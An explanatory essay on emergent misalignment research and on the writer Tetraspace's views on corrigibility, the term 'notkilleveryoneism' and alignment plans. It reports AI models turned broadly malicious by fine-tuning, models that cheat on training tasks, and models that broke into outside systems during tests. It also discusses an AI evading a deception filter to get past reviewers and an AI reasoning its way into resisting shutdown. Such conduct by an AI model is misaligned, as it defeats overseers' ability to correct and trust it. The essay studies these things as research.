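This is the best measurement supporting a thin mask, but it covers only refusals, and the thinness depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models in stages and measured how strongly training suppressed each token of an unsafe answer. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0, compared with 3.3 under a standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal signs of recognising harm grew clearer as a harmful answer went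 on, although they were clear only at the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn. A model can therefore recognise that an answer is harmful even where its training does little to suppress it.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment that looks most like a glimpse of the monster. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The resulting model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment. It largely disappeared when they presented the same flawed code as material for a security course.

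This could mean that a small amount of bad training knocked off the mask, or that it changed which mask the model wore. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task, and how that person would behave elsewhere. Someone who slips security holes into other people's programs is probably not conscientious or helpful in other situations either.

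*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), the full study behind that summary, found the effect well beyond code. The team trained GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

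They then compared the model's activations before and after the fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into features that people can often interpret. From 2.1 million features they picked ten that strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most powerful, which they named the "toxic persona", responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models reduced them. Further training on about 120 examples of secure code removed nearly all the misalignment that the insecure code had caused.

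These results suggest that fine-tuning changes the mask rather than damaging it. If it only damaged the mask, the stated purpose of the flawed code should have made little difference. *The persona selection model* cites a similar result, in which the broad effect also vanished when the user's prompt explicitly asked for insecure code. The character that appears is also very human. Some of its answers read like those of "a comically evil character", as Wang and colleagues put it, and an inscrutable alien would be unlikely to suggest a Ponzi scheme. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o without safety training. It gave some harmful answers in a few narrow areas from the start, but became broadly malicious only after training on the bad advice, so the absence of safety training was not enough to reveal a monster. This version had still been trained as an assistant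 in other ways, so it was not a bare base model.

Nadaf tested the persona account more directly in July 2026, on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He ran the model on the same response twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, so the difference in activations reflected how the model represented the speaker. When he fine-tuned the model on bad data while blocking the directions that carried this difference, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking random directions did not change the rate. Adding the reckless direction to a model that had not been fine-tuned on bad data raised the rate to as high as 45.4%.

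However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the model may have had nothing to generalise. In Nadaf's own fine-tuning runs, the security-course version of the code produced at least as many misaligned answers as the plain version, which weakens the argument from stated purpose, at least for a model of this size. He also found the directions in a model that had already had assistant training, so they may not date from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) partly addresses this last problem. In OLMo-3, another open model, directions for four character traits appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining and could still steer the finished assistant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that a model's activations on the test questions before any bad fine-tuning helped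 to predict how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

But the new mask is not always a consistent character. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) treats the misaligned persona, usually called "evil", as a second privileged character alongside the Assistant. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. All the resulting behavior they describe was harmful, but some of the models described themselves as misaligned while others still identified as aligned AI systems. The second group could be playing a hypocrite, a character common in the training text, but the fine-tuning could also have changed their conduct without installing a character at all. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites another difficulty, which is that prompting a model to play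 an evil persona produced a different pattern of harmful answers across questions than narrow fine-tuning did. That is odd if both bring out the same character.

A change of mask and thin training can also occur together. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) summarises work in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat on their training tasks. Standard alignment training made the models behave safely in chat, but they stayed misaligned as agents, so the good character covered only situations that resembled the training. When the researchers used extra documents to break the association between cheating and being bad, the wider misalignment disappeared, as one would expect from the persona account.

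To tell a monster from a change of mask, researchers would need to look for an aim that stays the same whichever character the model plays. They could have one model play several people with opposed values and check whether they all nudge events towards the same outcome, one that none of them would want and that training never rewarded. Consistent evidence of such an aim would be hard to explain without something behind the masks. If training had rewarded the aim, a simple router would explain it just as well. The fine-tuning experiments don't test for this, because they measure how often a model's answers are bad, not whether the bad answers serve a common purpose.

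## Tetraspace's other writing on AI risk

Tetraspace's other writing about AI is mostly about whether people could stay in control of systems far more capable than the ones in those experiments. Much of it is short comments on LessWrong. In one, Tetraspace mentioned a plan to write something longer on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals people intend, and noted that the prediction market Manifold gave a 40% chance that Tetraspace would produce a write-up to be proud of.

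### The name "notkilleveryoneism"

Tetraspace's profile claims credit for naming "notkilleveryoneism", but no independent evidence confirms it. legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, a dictionary entry based on Wiktionary data, says Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term in 2023. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, and has a far larger audience than Tetraspace. He may have spread a word that someone else suggested, but neither the profile nor the dictionary entry identifies a first use that would settle who coined it.

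The idea was in circulation by February 2023. In *AI #1*, the first of his weekly newsletters on AI, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote of "AI Don't-Kill-Everyoneism" and defined it as the desire that AI not kill all people or wipe out all value in the universe. *AI 3* had a running feature on "Bad NotKillEveryoneism Takes". On 21 March, MIRI published Nate Soares's post *Deep Deceptiveness*, whose first sentence describes its subject as an "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem".

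As the brackets in that sentence suggest, the older words had become unreliable. *Alignment and safety part one* recalls a time when people divided the field into "short-term safety" and "long-term safety". The first term covered two almost unrelated subjects, the fairness of algorithms and the prevention of self-driving car crashes, while the second implied that any threat to human existence was far off. Some researchers adopted "alignment" for the specific problem of stopping a superintelligent system from going rogue and killing everyone, but its meaning began to broaden too. Others disliked "safety" because it implied that a harmless but useless machine would count as success. Mowshowitz complained that racism and inequality in current AI systems, which he called a very real problem, were "hijacking" the term "AI safety". The word "notkilleveryoneism" is harder to apply to other work,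 such as a filter for rude answers, which a company can describe as safety work.

The word "notkilleveryoneism" is clumsy, which protects it but also limits its appeal. LessWrong's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* page lists a post by the user bhauth titled *"notkilleveryoneism" sounds dumb*. Another forum commenter complained that Yudkowsky had campaigned for the new term without success, so the movement had no name that its members accepted. Critics then had to choose between "AI safety", which they were told was inaccurate, and "doomers", which they were told was rude.

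The word "notkilleveryoneism" also overstates the danger for people who don't expect everyone to die. *Response to nostalgebraist* defended the "notkilleveryoneism" pitch because it doesn't depend on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, and gives anyone who would rather not be murdered by an AI a reason to care. A commenter objected that the arguments for an AI killing literally everyone are weak, and put the chance below 50% even if a misaligned AI took over. The commenter argued that the AI might be slightly kind, as humans probably wouldn't kill every alien they met, or might gain something by trading with people or sparing them. The commenter still saw a substantial chance of at least a billion deaths.

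The same commenter drew a comparison with someone who works to keep Vladimir Putin from gaining more power because they fear a catastrophic war and lasting bad government. Calling this work "Putin not-kill-everybody-in-US-ism" would be misleading, the commenter argued, although Putin might conceivably kill everybody there. The post's author replied that they didn't personally use the word, and accepted that they should keep estimates of extinction separate from estimates of AI takeover.

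This is a good objection to the word as a forecast, but a weaker one to the word as the name of a goal, since people can sensibly work to prevent an outcome they think unlikely. Even as a goal, though, it leaves out futures in which people survive but permanently lose any say in what happens. The word suits Tetraspace, who expects a superintelligence to use people's atoms for something else, better than it suits many others in the field. Worley (2023), in *AI Notkilleveryoneism*, had the opposite complaint. He was glad that people could at last discuss the danger openly, but still found it strange to say that the stakes were higher than "merely killing all humans".

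### Five meanings of corrigibility

Tetraspace's most systematic piece on AI is a LessWrong post, *Some subtypes of taskishness / corrigibility*. It dates from 2024 or later, since it discusses a proposal Max Harms published that year. Tetraspace complains that researchers use "corrigibility", the willingness to accept correction, for several different properties. The post sorts five of them by how much a good outcome depends on the AI rather than its human operator.

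"Sponge corrigibility" is at the operator's end. A sponge follows orders because it isn't very smart and its developers have trained it to do roughly that. Tetraspace's example is GPT-4, which does what a user asks and then stops, much like ordinary software. The agents of 2026 fit this category less well. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published that September, describes Claude models that broke into real outside systems during security tests and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

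The next category is boundedness, or myopia. A bounded AI is smart but doesn't think about certain parts of the world, so it never considers some strategies that would help it resist correction. Tetraspace puts several of Yudkowsky's suggestions in this category. One is to build an AI's reasoning from "for" loops, which repeat a set number of times, instead of "while" loops, which can run as long as a condition holds. Another is to limit how far the AI models other minds, in case it ends up running a copy of an agent that isn't corrigible.

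The weakness of a myopic agent is that it doesn't care what the agents it builds will do later. Suppose it cares only about how many paperclips exist by tonight, and can build either of two successors. One makes ten paperclips today and shuts down, and the other makes ten a day forever. Both do equally well today, so the myopic agent has no reason to prefer the one that stops. It might even build the one that never stops, though neither it nor anyone else wanted an endless paperclip factory, because a program without a stopping rule is simpler.

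Tetraspace suggests that a bounded AI might at least have trouble planning its way out of its bounds, because the benefits of thinking about a part of the world lie in that part. *Deep Deceptiveness* gives a reason to doubt this. Soares imagines an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory, and whose developers have trained it to drop any thought that leads towards deceiving them. Long instructions take longer to go through because people review them. The AI can't think about the review, but it can notice the delays and treats them like any other obstacle.

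When its attempts to explain the delays keep breaking off, the AI translates the problem into an abstract graph, a format it also uses for strategy games and network routing. There it finds that it should send about a dozen small requests first, then the long one on a particular weekday. In the laboratory, this plan gets the instructions past the reviewers. The filter against deception never operated on graphs, and extending it to them might have made the AI worse at games. Soares calls the details of the story unlikely, and it is a thought experiment rather than evidence about any real system. But it shows how an AI that is blocked from thinking about deception can still get the benefits of deception through reasoning that the filter doesn't cover.

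The third kind, "reflectively stable taskishness", is meant to address the problem in the paperclip example. A taskish AI does a limited job, as a tool would, and this one also wants to remain a tool. It builds a successor only if the successor will be equally correctable. Tetraspace explains how this differs from boundedness using the shutdown button problem from *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Soares and colleagues. In this problem, an agent must shut down when someone presses its button, must not prevent anyone from pressing it, and must not press it itself. Tetraspace thinks boundedness could meet these requirements. The paper also requires that any agents the first agent builds obey the button, and this takes an agent that cares what its successors will be like.

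"Deep corrigibility" requires more. A deeply corrigible AI behaves as if it were unfinished and its makers might have made mistakes that it can't see. Tetraspace imagines one reading its own code and finding a bug. It repairs the bug or shuts itself down, whether the bug would make it cover the universe in paperclips or create a diverse utopia full of thriving civilisations. Nobody asked it for a utopia, and its judgement that the result would be a utopia could be one of the mistakes. Tetraspace adds that the AI only has to act this way. Reasoning from its makers' point of view would be the most natural way to do that, but perhaps not the only one.

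Some people hope that deep corrigibility is a "basin of attraction", a target that a system moves towards once it is close enough. A slightly corrigible AI would notice its shortcomings and correct them. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, compared the process to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of across a balance beam, where any slip is fatal. Harms's CAST proposal relies on the same hope.

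The paperclip example tests this idea well because the myopic agent's small fault grows in the next generation. The ravine exists only if an AI cares about its remaining faults and can recognise them. If its idea of corrigibility is slightly wrong, it will check its successors against the wrong standard and approve them.

The last kind, "solving outer alignment", leaves the outcome almost entirely to the AI. Outer alignment means specifying the right goal. An AI that aimed to do what humans want, but was somewhat uncertain what that is, would ask questions, avoid drastic changes and shut down on request, because humans want all of this. The approach is attractive because the world is full of evidence about human preferences, whereas corrigibility is a strange property that so far exists mainly in mathematics. But Tetraspace regards it as a full solution to alignment that happens to produce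 corrigible behaviour, and a forum comment explains why uncertainty alone is a poor substitute.

That comment concerns the problem of fully updated deference. Suppose an AI's goal is a formula that its makers wrote to capture human wishes. The AI thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 points by the formula and a 40% chance of being worth −20, while shutting down is worth zero. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the AI lets people switch it off. It then gathers more evidence, including the fact that people still want to switch it off, and becomes 99% sure that the plan is worth 10 points. Going ahead now has an expected value of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, so the AI has a reason to resist being switched off.

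If the formula was slightly wrong, the AI has become very sure about the wrong thing. Tetraspace argues that an AI will naturally obey humans only if it believes that, judged by its actual goal, they are more correct than it will ever be. If that goal matches what humans will eventually pursue, its makers have already solved outer alignment. If it doesn't, the AI will stop accepting correction once it has learned enough.

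*All of Tetraspace's Comments + Replies* also includes a sketch of what corrigibility might look like in practice. Tetraspace thinks that until an AI has a good and coherent account of human wishes to aim at, it should explain each step of its self-improvement, ask permission, avoid doing anything weird and stop when told. The user mako yass replied that "comprehensible self-improvement seems fake". In this commenter's view, people made the improvements of the previous five years without understanding them first. They tried things, a number went up, and the explanations came years later.

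The reply weakens the part of the proposal that relies on explanation, since permission means little when the person giving it can't understand the request. It is less of a problem for the rule that the AI should stop when told, because an operator can use an off switch without understanding the machine.

### Reasons, plans and deadlines

Tetraspace doesn't think alignment is impossible in principle. In one comment, Tetraspace considers the mathematical operation that returns whichever input gives a function its highest value. This operation is "smarter than god" and perfectly aligned with the function. It never swaps the function for a more rational one, so superior ability doesn't by itself prevent a system from faithfully pursuing someone else's goal. The example is also a warning, because the operation doesn't correct typing errors either and will maximise the wrong function if given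 one.

Tetraspace is unimpressed by appeals to expert opinion as a reason to believe AI is dangerous. Tetraspace argues that expert belief doesn't make AI dangerous, and that the experts who worry about it were persuaded by something other than a survey of experts. Relying on expert opinion would also have misled people in 2000, when Yudkowsky was among the first to think about the problem in its modern form. Nor does it help much in finding a solution, because knowing only that experts are worried doesn't tell a researcher what mathematics to write, and a politician who knows only that will tend to seek a compromise between the experts and other constituents. Tetraspace accepts that expert opinion is some evidence, since experts are right more often than chance, but thinks better reasoning is available.

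Another forum commenter argued for relying on experts, because most people distrust their own intuitions about unfamiliar dangers. They followed climatologists on global warming and doctors on smoking, and on AI they are likely to look to the scientists and company heads who signed a public statement about the risk in 2023. This is a good account of how opinion changes, but it mostly doesn't undermine Tetraspace's argument. Trusting the signatories may be reasonable for someone with an hour to spend on the question, but working on the problem requires understanding the reasons behind their view.

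In a comment from July 2023 or earlier, Tetraspace also described how a plan that critics mock as "the AI does our alignment homework" might work. Developers would train a language model to be good at mathematics and fine-tune it for honesty, while keeping it weak enough for people to check that it was honest. They would then have it produce precise pieces of alignment theory, slowly and showing its work. Human assistants would help where this let the developers use a less intelligent model. Finally, human programmers would use the theory to build a much more powerful, corrigible system that could do difficult engineering and had no information about humans.

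Mathematics is a clever choice of task. A powerful engineering project would require a model that could outdo human engineers, and so one that was dangerously smart. Tetraspace thinks a good piece of alignment mathematics is "fairly uniquely pinned down", so people could recognise it as right even if a weaker model produced it. Tetraspace compares it to expected utility theory, the standard mathematics of choice under uncertainty. Tetraspace guesses that a model able to do this work could probably copy itself across the internet but couldn't design proteins to order, so the developers could contain it by keeping its code secret.

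Tetraspace nevertheless has little hope for the plan, because it relies on ordinary machine learning and whoever carries it out can't limit where things will go wrong. In a footnote to the claim that the model would be weak enough to be safe, Tetraspace asks how anyone would know, given that it is "a giant pile of tensors" (arrays of numbers). Tetraspace later added a link to a longer debate in which Soares argued against such plans and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued for them.

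A computer can check that a proof is valid, but not that its definitions describe what people care about. The post on corrigibility illustrates this difficulty, since researchers who mean five different things by "corrigible" would have to agree on a definition before a proof about corrigibility could reassure them.

In another comment, Tetraspace describes how alignment research could succeed but come too late. Tetraspace supposes that the research goes at full speed and would be good enough to prevent disaster by 2042, but that someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable as people across the board, in 2037, and the world is still destroyed. The dates are illustrative, and the conclusion is that the order of the two events matters more than the speed of either. Tetraspace would like to make AGI wait for alignment, or at least to delay it, but grants that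 this may be impossible or too difficult to be worth much effort. Tetraspace mentions boycotting language models as one small measure, since it would make research that may lead to AGI less profitable. Worley reached a similar view from the difficulty of the problem, writing that people may have to manage it through social coordination for a long time before they find technical solutions.

The arithmetic is correct, but it treats the two dates as independent. If alignment researchers learn most from studying systems close to AGI, then delaying those systems by five years also delays some of the research, and AGI in 2042 might still come too soon. The homework plan has this dependency, because it can't start without capable models. Under that plan, a pause would be most valuable after models could help with the mathematics but before anyone built the system the mathematics was for.
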